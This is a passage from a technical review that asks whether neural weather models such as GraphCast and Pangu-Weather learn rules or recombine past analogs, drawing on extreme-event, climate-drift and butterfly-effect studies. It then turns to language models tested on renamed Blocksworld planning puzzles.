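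They attribute GraphCast's success to translocation. The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, the ordinary type of storm outside the tropics, in which warm, moist air meets cold air. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with at least as much rain, up to 126 millimeters in 12 hours. The storm was also a favorable case for recombining, because the southerly wind and the humidity at Dubai were each high but not unprecedented for the area. Only their combination was unprecedented, and it carried more moisture northward than any earlier state there.

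They also computed GraphCast's *effective receptive field*, the parts of the input that affect a given output. They calculated how much the rain forecast six hours ahead at one point near Dubai would change if each input value changed slightly. Nearby values mattered most, but the forecast was also sensitive to values from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They argue that GraphCast could therefore have drawn on storms in other regions while learning to forecast rain at Dubai.

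The receptive field is weak evidence for translocation, because it describes which parts of today's weather affect the forecast, whereas translocation concerns which past storms shaped the parameters. A network that considers only a small window around each point can still learn about Dubai from Florida if it uses the same parameters in both places, as the convolutional networks of Kamb and Ganguli did, while a network with a global view but separate parameters for every location could not. GraphCast's use of the same parameters throughout its grid is a better argument for translocation. Some of the distant sensitivity is probably spurious, since even sound travels only about 6,500 kilometers in six hours.

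Demonstrating translocation clearly would require removing comparable storms elsewhere in the world from the training data and retraining GraphCast, which Sun and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. The case for translocation at Dubai therefore rests mainly on the cyclone experiment, which used a different network and a different type of storm.

Sun and colleagues looked for extrapolation in five of the wettest extratropical cyclones in the Northern Hemisphere from 2020 to 2023, each of which produced about 90 to 100 millimeters of precipitation in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast between 30 and 60 millimeters for these storms. Sun and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is unlikely to explain GraphCast's Dubai forecast, since the model struggles with storms that are rare but still within its training range.

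These five storms are a poor test of extrapolation, though, because the training data included stronger ones. GraphCast's forecasts were too low for some other reason, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it could also have hidden an ability to extrapolate. They also chose the storms for their extreme observed rain, and five-day forecasts tend to be too low for storms chosen that way.

### Searching for analogs everywhere

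One would expect translocation from a lookup that matches small regions and searches the whole globe for them. A forecaster who used van den Dool's local method and copied only past weather around Dubai could never have forecast more than 33 millimeters of rain. If she searched all regions between 20 and 50 degrees north, she could choose from many storms with over 60 millimeters.

The cyclone experiment fits this kind of lookup equally well. The Western Pacific accounted for about half of the strong-cyclone states. By the formula of Platzer and colleagues, deleting that half would put the nearest analog only about 26 percent farther away if three quantities had to match, and the increase would be smaller if more did. Deleting strong cyclones everywhere would leave no suitable analogs. A global search for local analogs would therefore do slightly worse after the first deletion and fail after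 the second, as the networks did. A network that had learned a general rule for cyclones, valid only over the strengths in its training data, would show the same pattern.

The two accounts differ on what happens when a storm moves to a new place. A storm copied from the Gulf Coast would still reflect the Gulf of Mexico, the terrain of the southern United States and the Earth's rotation at that latitude. A rule would adapt the storm to the sea, terrain and latitude of the Persian Gulf. GraphCast receives latitude and terrain as inputs, so it could make these adjustments. Its Dubai forecast was accurate to within one or two six-hour steps after 20 steps of feeding its output back in, which would be difficult for a method that pasted in weather from elsewhere. But a single forecast is not enough to determine how much of the adjustment came from a rule.

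### Local records of heat, cold and wind

Results from a single storm can be misleading, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, on every local record over land outside the Antarctic. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighboring points in the same event.

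The neural models were mostly more accurate than HRES for the weather as a whole, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking events at almost every range, with its largest advantage in the first few days. The neural models forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event exceeded the old record, as if each place had a soft upper limit on its forecasts. Zhang and colleagues say that the models "essentially interpolate between observed historical weather patterns", in other words that they blend past cases.

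A forecaster who blended past weather from the same place would miss each new record by at least the margin by which it was broken. But a network that drew freely on other regions should be able to forecast temperatures above a local record, since a temperature that breaks the record in Siberia is common in Spain. Either these networks transfer much less between regions for heat than they seem to for rain, or something else limits their forecasts to local records.

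The way these models are trained is another cause. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each issue a single forecast, and their training favors one near the middle of the possible outcomes. GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi to minimize absolute error. Suppose the record at some place is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 60 percent chance of reaching 38°C and a 40 percent chance of reaching 42°C. The average, 39.6°C, minimizes the expected squared error, and the median, 38°C, minimizes the expected absolute error. A model that forecasts either value will never forecast a record on such days, although records occur on 40 percent of them. A physical model computes one possible outcome, so it will forecast a record on about 40 percent of these days, though often on the wrong ones.

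*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with three neural models on records set in 2022. Zhang also led the records study. The table shows the results for heat, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records it missed | Its record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
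|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES scores best when researchers evaluate only the occasions when a record fell, because this counts misses but ignores false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that counts both, the neural models did better than HRES at longer ranges. That score is also biased, since it penalizes false alarms more than misses, so they also measured how well each forecast separated occasions when a record fell from those when it did not, regardless of how often the model predicted one. By this measure the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

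Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the objection, so they also scored only the occasions when a model forecast a record, and HRES still did better. However, in their main comparison they checked HRES against ECMWF's operational estimates and the neural models against ERA5, while Biegert and colleagues checked all four models against the operational estimates.

Ensemble forecasts avoid most of this difficulty because no single member has to lie in the middle of the possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google ensemble models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physical ensemble. It uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For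 record heat three days ahead in 2022, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 percent better than the physical ensemble and GenCast 21 percent better. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the two neural ensembles.

Much of that gap comes from a known fault of the physical ensemble, which gives too narrow a range of surface temperatures. After a standard statistical correction, it completely missed about as few records as the neural ensembles did, but its Brier score for records was still worse than theirs.

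The results also depend on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimates contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The ranking of the neural and physical ensembles against ERA5 varied with the time of day and the measure. The neural ensembles kept a smaller lead of 7 to 10 percent in three-day forecasts when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

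Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspected ensemble models would have similar difficulty with unprecedented events. Wessel and colleagues' results do not support this for local heat records. The neural ensembles gave record temperatures about the right probability overall, which they could not have done by blending past temperatures from the same place and month. The results provide little evidence about heat beyond anything seen on Earth. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they leave open whether the ensembles' advantage extends to rarer events such as tropical cyclones and extreme rain.

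### Forecasts in colder and warmer climates

Climate change shifts the whole distribution of weather instead of adding a single extreme event. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran ten-day forecasts with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, starting from every day of three years. The years were 1955, which was about 1.4°C colder than 2023 and lies outside the training period; 2023 itself; and 2049 in a physical climate simulation, which was about 1.5°C warmer than 2023.

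All three models produced useful forecasts in all three climates. Typical errors were about as large for 2049 as for 2023, and somewhat larger for 1955. But the forecasts also drifted towards the climate of the training data. Starting from 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3°C over ten days. Starting from 2049, AIFS cooled by 0.04°C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07°C a day, though Pangu-Weather already cools by about 0.03°C a day in today's climate. GraphCast's global average hardly changed, but only because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans.

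A lookup of whole states would have lost most of the extra warmth in the first step, since every state it could return comes from the cooler training period. AIFS lost about 0.4°C in ten days, roughly a quarter of the temperature difference between 2023 and 2049. However, the locally incremental method would also keep the warmth, because it adds a change to the present state, as GraphCast does.

The test is also easier than it sounds. The global average temperature in 2049 is outside the training range, but 1.5°C is much less than the usual day-to-day change in many places. Most local weather in 2049 will therefore resemble something in the record, either from the same place or from somewhat closer to the equator. Rackow and colleagues suggest another reason for the good results. Their simulation used a version of ECMWF's physical model, and the developers of AIFS and GraphCast had fine-tuned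 both networks on data from that model.

The geographical pattern of the drift looks more like reliance on stored conditions. Over land, the models cooled most where 2049 was warmest relative to 2023. All three also cooled the air strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where much of the sea ice had disappeared in the simulation. The networks have no input for sea ice, so their forecasts drifted towards temperatures typical of a sea that still had ice. A physical model without that input would make a similar error if its developers had built in today's ice. The drift is evidence that the networks have absorbed typical conditions for each place, much as Aurora and AIFS had absorbed typical June temperatures, but it does not show that they forecast daily weather by lookup.

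### Smoothing, rarity and lookup

The literature offers three explanations for weak forecasts of extreme events, and different experiments support different ones. The best evidence for smoothing comes from FuXi's forecasts of the Dubai storm, which predicted 25 millimeters of rain five days ahead and 44 millimeters one day ahead. Both forecasts relied on the same training data, so the rarity of such storms at Dubai cannot explain the difference.

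Sun and colleagues show that both FuXi and GraphCast produce too little fine detail in their rain forecasts, and that in FuXi the loss of detail grows rapidly with forecast time. Neural networks generally learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones. The scoring also favors blurred forecasts, because a model that puts a heavy shower 50 kilometers from its true position is penalized twice, once for missing rain where it fell and once for predicting rain where it didn't. Developers also trained FuXi to keep its errors low over long forecast ranges, at which the position of a shower is unpredictable.

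Smoothing doesn't explain the result of the cyclone experiment, because all the FourCastNet versions had the same design and training procedure, and only those trained without strong cyclones stalled. Their training data contained no strong cyclones at all, so developers could not have given these storms more weight during training, as they can with rare events.

GraphCast's low forecasts for the wettest storms of 2020 to 2023 could come from smoothing or from the scarcity of comparable storms in the training data. Lookup is especially hard to distinguish from smoothing because a network trained on squared error should return the average of the states that could follow the present one, and a forecaster who blends the successors of close analogs estimates the same average from past cases. Both explanations therefore predict that single-forecast models will underestimate extremes. Ensembles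 perform better, which suggests that much of the underestimate came from averaging rather than from a limit in what the networks had learned.

The failure with unseen Category 5 cyclones remains the best evidence for a limit of that kind, though weak storms may not contain enough information about strong ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that networks might learn some other types of extreme from weaker examples, and similar experiments are under way for rain. In a conference abstract, *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) describe training one network on a simulation of Western Europe and another on the same simulation with the heaviest rain masked. The abstract reports no results.

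Unlike the real record, a simulation can run long enough to show how often extreme events occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of weather from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, and then ran the network 50,000 times to count heat waves over France and the US Midwest. The counts were wrong even for heat waves that recur every few decades, which the training data must have included, so the network's errors cannot come only from an inability to extrapolate.

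Lancelin and colleagues then used the same network to choose which PlaSim simulations to continue. They ran 400 simulations side by side, pausing at intervals to have the network forecast which ones were heading towards a heat wave. They duplicated the promising simulations, dropped others, and corrected the final probabilities for this selection. The resulting estimates were accurate for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The network could therefore identify states more likely to lead to heat far beyond anything in its 100 training years, even though it could not reliably simulate that heat itself. This is more than one would expect from a memory of past heat waves alone, though an analog forecaster could also rank the simulations by what followed similar states.

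### Unprecedented storms from ordinary hurricanes

Some researchers have begun to produce gray swans deliberately. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) turned ordinary hurricanes into storms like Sandy, which took an unusual turn west in 2012 and struck the US East Coast. They used NeuralGCM, a partly learned Google model in which a conventional solver calculates the large-scale motion of the air from physical equations and a neural network corrects for the processes the solver leaves out.

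NeuralGCM is *differentiable*, so a computer can work backwards from a forecast to find how each value in the starting state affected it. Developers normally use such calculations to train a model, but Hakim and Agrawal kept the parameters fixed and adjusted the starting state instead. They began with the weather of September 22, 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was over the Atlantic, and adjusted it to minimize the pressure forecast for two days later near the point where Sandy had made landfall. A penalty kept the changes small. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the forecast storm turned west and deepened to 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy and 976 for the unaltered forecast, in which Fiona continued towards Nova Scotia.

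The same procedure worked for four other hurricanes, with pressures from 922 to 936 hectopascals. Most of the effect came from changes to the winds and temperatures outside the hurricane, especially in a trough of low pressure that then merged with it. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting state, none of the forecasts came close. The required trough was about as cold over Virginia as the coldest air weather balloons have measured there at that time of year since the early 1960s. Hakim and Agrawal therefore present the storms as plausible but cannot say how probable they are.

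These results do not show that a learned network can extrapolate, because NeuralGCM includes equations of motion that apply to any state. The storms are also unprecedented mainly for their location, since hurricanes elsewhere have reached lower pressures. The main experiments used grid cells about 300 kilometers wide, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, although a version with cells a quarter as wide produced a similar storm of 929 hectopascals. Hakim and Agrawal propose confirming the results with a detailed physical model. They also suggest adding known numbers of such storms to the training data of purely learned networks, to find out how many examples a network needs to forecast one.

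## Changing the starting state of a weather model

A numerical model uses the equations of motion to compute how any change in its starting state develops. An analog forecaster uses the starting state mainly to choose past cases from an archive. The two should therefore respond differently when a change is too small to affect which cases are chosen, and when it makes the starting state unlike anything in the archive.

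### What lookup predicts for a tiny change

This example again uses the map x → 4x(1−x), with an archive of 0.30→0.84, 0.40→0.96 and 0.50→1.00. The true values that follow 0.42 and 0.43 differ by 0.006. Copying the nearest case, 0.40, gives a forecast of 0.96 for both, so the difference disappears. The locally incremental method adds the same change to both starting values, which keeps their difference at 0.01. The locally linear method multiplies the starting difference by its fitted slope of 0.4, which gives 0.004.

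Two copied forecasts differ only when the search picks different past cases. The starting values 0.445 and 0.455 are 0.01 apart, but their nearest cases are 0.40 and 0.50, so the copied forecasts are 0.96 and 1.00. These are ten times as far apart as the true outcomes. For the weather of a whole hemisphere, even good matches are so distant that a tiny change in the starting state would almost never alter which one is nearest. Two nearly identical starts would usually get identical forecasts and occasionally get the weather that followed two different days.

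If a forecaster searched for analogs separately in many small regions, even a tiny change to the starting state would switch the analog in some of them. Making the change 100 times smaller would make the switches 100 times rarer, but each jump would be just as large. The average squared difference between the forecasts would fall only 100-fold, compared with 10,000-fold under a smooth rule. Smaller initial differences would therefore seem to grow faster. They also grow faster in the real atmosphere, but for a different reason.

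### Why small differences limit forecasts

If errors of every size doubled in a day, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately would extend forecasts by about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement would add ten more. But suppose smaller errors double faster, so that the last doubling takes a day, the one before it half a day, the one before that a quarter of a day, and so on. All the doublings together then take less than two days, however small the starting error.

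This is the *butterfly effect* in the strict sense. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, attribute it mainly to convection, the rising air in showers and thunderstorms. Water condensing in that air releases heat, and tiny differences grow very quickly before spreading to larger scales. Current forecasts start with larger errors, which grow by a slower process at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. On average, the faster process would take over only if forecasters reduced the initial uncertainty to 10 or 20 percent of its current level.

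### The first test, on Pangu-Weather

Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model. They ran five forecasts with each model from slightly different starting states for June 26, 2021, when there was strong convection over North America. In one set of runs, the differences between starting states were as large as the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and in another they were 1,000 times smaller. They measured the spread among the five forecasts by the variance of the horizontal wind at 300 hectopascals, high in the atmosphere.

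With realistic uncertainty in the starting state, the two models behaved similarly. The spread among the forecasts grew by a factor of about 1.7 a day in ICON. In Pangu-Weather it shrank during the first day, when the network smoothed out small features, and then grew by a factor of about 2.2 a day.

When the starting states differed only by tiny amounts, ICON's spread grew very rapidly for the first few hours and slowed to the ordinary rate after about two days. Pangu-Weather's spread grew only 3.1-fold in three days, hardly more than the 2.3-fold growth with realistic uncertainty, and was by then about 100,000 times too small. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

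This result counts against copying whole states, which would have made the five forecasts identical after one step. A locally linear lookup would be expected to produce this result, because such a lookup multiplies tiny differences by slopes fitted to the much larger differences between stored cases, like those Lorenz used to measure error growth. But a learned dynamical model could behave the same way, because the output of any smooth function changes roughly in proportion to a sufficiently small change in its input.

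### Six signs of the butterfly effect

In the follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and the partly physical NeuralGCM from the same date. They ran some on both graphics processors (GPUs) and ordinary processors (CPUs). They looked for six signs of the butterfly effect, and the runs fell into two groups.

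| Sign | ICON | Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs | GraphCast and GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny differences grow very fast at first | Yes | No | To varying degrees |
| They grow mainly where it rains | Yes | No | No |
| Their pattern differs from ordinary forecast uncertainty | Yes | No | Varies |
| They peak early on at small scales | Yes | No | Partly |
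| Diverging and converging winds drive most of the growth | Yes | No | No |
| Reducing the initial error eventually stops helping | Yes, at 12–13 days | No | Yes for GraphCast and NeuralGCM, at 15–17 days; weak signs in the others |

In the most detailed ICON run, with grid cells 2.5 kilometers wide, the spread grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Even ICON with 80-kilometer cells, about as smooth as most of the neural models, showed all six signs at least qualitatively.

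The second group's partial success came from numerical noise. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost their fast initial growth entirely when run on CPUs, and GraphCast's spread fell by a factor of about five. Selz and Craig think the likely cause is the reduced precision of GPU calculations, which introduces rounding errors larger than the imposed differences. The noise was spread fairly evenly over the map, whereas ICON's differences grew where it was raining. At small scales, the noise stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level that real uncertainty would reach.

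Selz and Craig looked directly for a limit to predictability by running 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of initial difference. In ICON, reducing the difference below about 10 percent of today's uncertainty brought smaller and smaller gains. In the first group of neural runs, each reduction extended the forecast by as much as the one before. They conclude that physics-based models are more reliable for studying this limit, and cite Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) for an alternative view.

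### Why the failure is weak evidence for lookup

Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data. Reanalysis maps are estimates of the atmosphere's state, and their errors are roughly 1,000 times as large as the reduced uncertainty in the experiments. Many true states are compatible with any given map, and training on squared error favors the average of their outcomes. Two maps that differ by a thousandth of the uncertainty are compatible with nearly the same true states, so the forecasts that minimize squared error are nearly the same for both. Even a network that learned everything possible from these data would therefore miss the butterfly effect.

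The failure of NeuralGCM supports this reading. NeuralGCM solves equations of motion, so nobody would call it a lookup, yet it showed none of the six signs of the butterfly effect once the noise was removed. Missing the butterfly effect is therefore not a reliable sign of retrieval.

Selz and Craig describe purely neural models as a revival of analog forecasting. They suggest that the networks find local analogs and "generalize them in a clever way", and that learning the butterfly effect would require much closer local analogs than the record contains. This interpretation is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it against the alternative that the networks learn a rule.

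Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame the training data, but for lacking small, fast motions. They think this lack is also what makes the models accurate. They trained networks on data from PlaSim and from their small system of slow and fast variables. Neither source involves errors in reconstructing the weather from observations, yet tiny differences still failed to grow rapidly. In the small system, they did grow rapidly when the training data included the fast variables and short time steps, although the network's design and squared-error training were unchanged.

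The less accurate one-hour version of Pangu-Weather also showed rapid growth when Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran it continuously. They do not claim that this is the real butterfly effect, because the growth was not always strongest where it rained and the smallest scales ended up with more spread than is physically possible.

One result in the same study looks more like lookup. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict the past from the present, and on ERA5 the backward forecasts stayed skillful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forward forecasts. Physical equations fail quickly when run backwards, because processes such as friction, which normally damp small errors, then amplify them. An analog forecaster would avoid this problem by reading off the state that came before the analog.

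Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider whether the networks learn weather as one might learn a video, which plays equally well in both directions. They do not accept this explanation, partly because networks given complete data from the small system blew up when run backwards. The equations also blow up in reverse, whereas copying or blending past cases never would.

### Ensemble models and small-scale noise

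Some neural models generate spread by adding random numbers during the calculation. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them (GenCast, FourCastNet 3, and the ensemble versions of AIFS and NeuralGCM) with ECMWF's physical ensemble. In all four, the spread moved towards larger scales over time, as it should. The paper reports that the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales, but only NeuralGCM provided a clear test of this. Its spread at scales of about 400 kilometers started more than ten times too low and never caught up. The other three started with about as much spread at that scale as is possible, so there was no room for growth.

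Chen and colleagues also tracked how wind energy moves between scales. In the atmosphere, the net transfer is from small scales to large ones. The three purely neural models did not reproduce this transfer at small scales, and in GenCast and AIFS energy built up there. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a summary of a study led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, describes GenCast's winds at scales below about 400 kilometers as resembling random noise. The team suspects that the noise is left over from the diffusion process.

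These faults are evidence against copying, because a copied map would have the small-scale winds of real weather. They are also evidence that the networks have not learned the equations of motion at those scales.

### Disturbances in an average atmosphere

Starting states unlike anything in the archive test the lookup account more severely. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023), Hakim and Masanam started Pangu-Weather from the average of many winters or summers, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and added a disturbance confined to one region.

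The average state would not normally stand still, so they subtracted the change that Pangu-Weather predicts for it. If N is one step of the model, x the current state and x̄ the average state, the next state is

N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄]

When x equals x̄, this gives x̄ again, so anything that develops must come from the disturbance.

By the same formula, a lookup of whole states would erase the disturbance in one step if the disturbed and undisturbed states had the same nearest analog, because copying would give N(x) = N(x̄). The locally incremental method would leave the disturbance stationary. If the disturbance changed which analog was nearest, the forecast would change across the globe at once, by the difference between two days of real weather. Hakim and Masanam expected an immediate global response, because nothing in the training ruled it out.

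One test of Pangu-Weather steadily warmed the air around Indonesia by 0.1°C a day in winter conditions. In theory, such heating draws in low-level wind along the equator, sets up a rotating wind on each side of it, and sends waves towards the poles. Pangu-Weather produced all three. After five days the pressure surfaces had shifted only slightly near the heating. By day 20 a chain of highs and lows had spread into both hemispheres, changing the height of the 500-hectopascal surface by more than 100 meters in places. The waves were stronger in the northern, winter hemisphere, as theory predicts.

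**An isolated trough.** A trough of low pressure at the western end of the North Pacific storm track moved east, and a surface cyclone formed ahead of it. By the fourth day the cyclone was almost directly beneath the trough, as happens when such storms mature. New troughs and ridges had by then spread as far as North America. Smaller cyclones resembling polar lows (compact winter storms over the sea) formed behind the main one. In summer conditions the cyclones were much weaker and there were no polar lows.

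**Low pressure without wind.** The third experiment lowered the 500-hectopascal surface by 100 meters in one region without adding the matching wind or temperature. In theory, air should flow towards the low and turn, because of the Earth's rotation, until it blows along the height contours. After one hour the wind blew inwards at about 5 meters per second. After three hours it had reached about 10 meters per second and begun to turn clockwise. After six it was nearly parallel to the contours, and the low's depth had shrunk from 100 meters to 58. On the equator the wind turned more slowly, and signals traveled east and west at about 20 meters per second, which is typical of tropical gravity waves.

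Hakim and Masanam placed weak low-pressure systems in the model's tropical Atlantic in late summer. Systems less than about 5 hectopascals deep did not intensify, while stronger ones grew rapidly. The stronger storms also took more northerly tracks, as real ones tend to. When they removed all the water vapor, a strong initial system decayed.

These results are good evidence that the model does not forecast by matching whole states to past cases. They are less conclusive about how accurate its learned physics is, because Hakim and Masanam compared the outcomes with published theory and observations, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model. They describe the agreement as qualitative.

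### What recombining could still explain

Matching one region at a time, as van den Dool's local method does, avoids most of these objections because a disturbance then affects only nearby points at each step.

The archive also contains many disturbances like those in two of the experiments. Hakim and Masanam built the trough and the hurricane seeds from the winds, temperatures and humidities that usually accompany low pressure at the chosen place, so the disturbances were typical of the record, even though their surroundings were not. Averaging what followed similar troughs in the past might well give a trough that moves east with a cyclone ahead of it.

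A single weighted sum of past maps cannot produce the threshold for hurricanes, because doubling the seed would double the response. But a local search could reproduce the threshold if weak lows in the record mostly faded and stronger ones developed.

A low without wind is the hardest case to forecast by recombining past weather maps. Away from the equator, a large low in the record almost always has winds circling it. A forecaster who matched the heights would therefore predict circling winds from the first step, whereas Pangu-Weather's wind first blew inwards and then turned. She could still build the windless low by adding and subtracting past maps, but to forecast it correctly she would have to estimate the effect of an imbalance between pressure and wind from the slight imbalances in the record and scale it up. That is equivalent to fitting a linear rule for how wind responds to pressure.

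Pangu-Weather evidently learned something like this rule, but FourCastNet's cyclones showed that neural models do not follow it exactly. Chen and colleagues cite Massimo Bonavita's similar 2024 finding that neural models have difficulty with the balance between wind and pressure.

Running the local analog method through the same four experiments would show how much of the agreement a plain search can produce. Pangu-Weather's advantage should be largest in the third experiment.

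### Later experiments of the same kind

In *Subseasonal Forecasting and MJO Teleconnections in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Peings, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed the tropical starting conditions of a purely neural model based on SFNO. They report that the model remained stable and represented the waves that travel from the tropics to higher latitudes. This agrees with the results of the heating experiment in a different network.

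Other models have done less well when researchers intervened during a forecast. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) ran FourCastNet, Aurora, Prithvi WxC and GraphCast for 60 days and partway through gave each model perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure. In a physical model, correcting one variable gradually corrects the others. Two of the four, both general-purpose "foundation" models, spread the corrections sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. The paper concludes that some of the models need more development before they can be relied on for such experiments.

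The successful corrections are weaker evidence for a learned rule than the windless low is. Temperature, wind and pressure are related in every stored state, so an analog forecaster who searched with the corrected temperatures would also tend to find more accurate winds.

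## Language tasks that training text does not cover

Sun and colleagues could test FourCastNet on storms stronger than any in its training data because they chose that data. Researchers outside the big AI companies cannot retrain a large chatbot, so they instead take a familiar task and change the words, numbers or conventions while keeping its logical structure. A lookup that matches wording should do much worse on the changed version, while a learned rule should work about equally well on both. Other researchers write new puzzles or use problems that nobody has solved, so that the training text cannot contain the answer.

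### A puzzle and its renamed twin

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle that AI researchers have used for decades. Blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and a hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange them. The hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it down only on the table or on another block with nothing on top.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used 600 Blocksworld puzzles from PlanBench, a set of planning tests that the same group built in 2022. PlanBench also contains Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzles with every action and fact renamed. In the example below, a blue block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one.

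| | Ordinary puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The blue block is on the orange block | Object b craves object c |
| | The red, blue and yellow blocks have nothing on top | Province object a, b and d |
| | The red, orange and yellow blocks are on the table | Planet object a, c and d |
| | The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Goal | The orange block is on the blue block | Object c craves object b |
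| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The renamed puzzle still contains everything needed to solve it, because the question lists what each action requires and changes. For example, "succumb" requires "pain object" and produces "harmony". Renaming does not affect a program that plans by rules. Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved all 600 puzzles in both versions, in about a quarter of a second each.

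The table shows how many of the 600 puzzles each language model solved without seeing a worked example. The score for DeepSeek R1 comes from *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025).

| Model | Ordinary | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 376 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 582 | 256 |
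| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

The first four models did about as badly on the renamed puzzles as one would expect from a lookup that matches words. A worked example helped GPT-4 only a little, raising its score to 26. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a dictionary explaining, for instance, that "harmony" means an empty hand. Language models translate well, and GPT-4 solved 35 percent of the ordinary puzzles, so it should have scored close to 35 percent if it could translate the puzzle, solve it and translate the answer back. It scored only 10 percent. GPT-4 could hardly use whatever it knew about stacking blocks when the puzzle was worded differently.

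### Reasoning models on renamed puzzles

OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 are *reasoning models*, which write a long working text before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts that reach a correct answer more likely. Valmeekam and colleagues described earlier language models as more or less approximate retrievers, but said that o1 seemed to have been trained to be "an approximate reasoner".

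PlanBench was public by then, so the renamed puzzles could have been in o1's training data. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore wrote a new version with random strings for names, and o1-preview solved 224 of its 600 puzzles. The model also had weaknesses unrelated to names, solving only 24 percent of 110 ordinary puzzles that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 puzzles impossible, it recognized this in 27 cases and gave a full but useless plan in 54.

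In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 300 four-block puzzles in 15 sets of replacement words. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent depending on the words. It did worst when the new words were logically related to one another, such as "plant" and "harvest", and better when they were unrelated. The choice of words would not affect a system that followed only the stated rules. It would probably affect people, since it is hard to keep in mind that "open" now means something unrelated to opening.

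One of the 15 sets used random strings. With that set, QwQ-32B identified the task as Blocksworld in its working text and solved it in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's training data included some version of the renamed puzzles. They saw no such recognition with the other sets.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also looked at the network's internal activity. The vectors for "attack" and for the word that meant "pick up" in another set were not very alike early in the working text, but they became much more alike over the first 7,000 tokens or so, as if the network were coming to represent the role each word played. Averaging the late vectors over all the sets and inserting them near the start of new attempts raised accuracy on one set from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent, so the vectors did help the model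 solve the puzzles. The model could hardly have retrieved these meanings, because almost nothing in its training text uses "attack" to mean picking up a block. The base model, without the reasoning training, showed similar changes when it was given QwQ-32B's working text.

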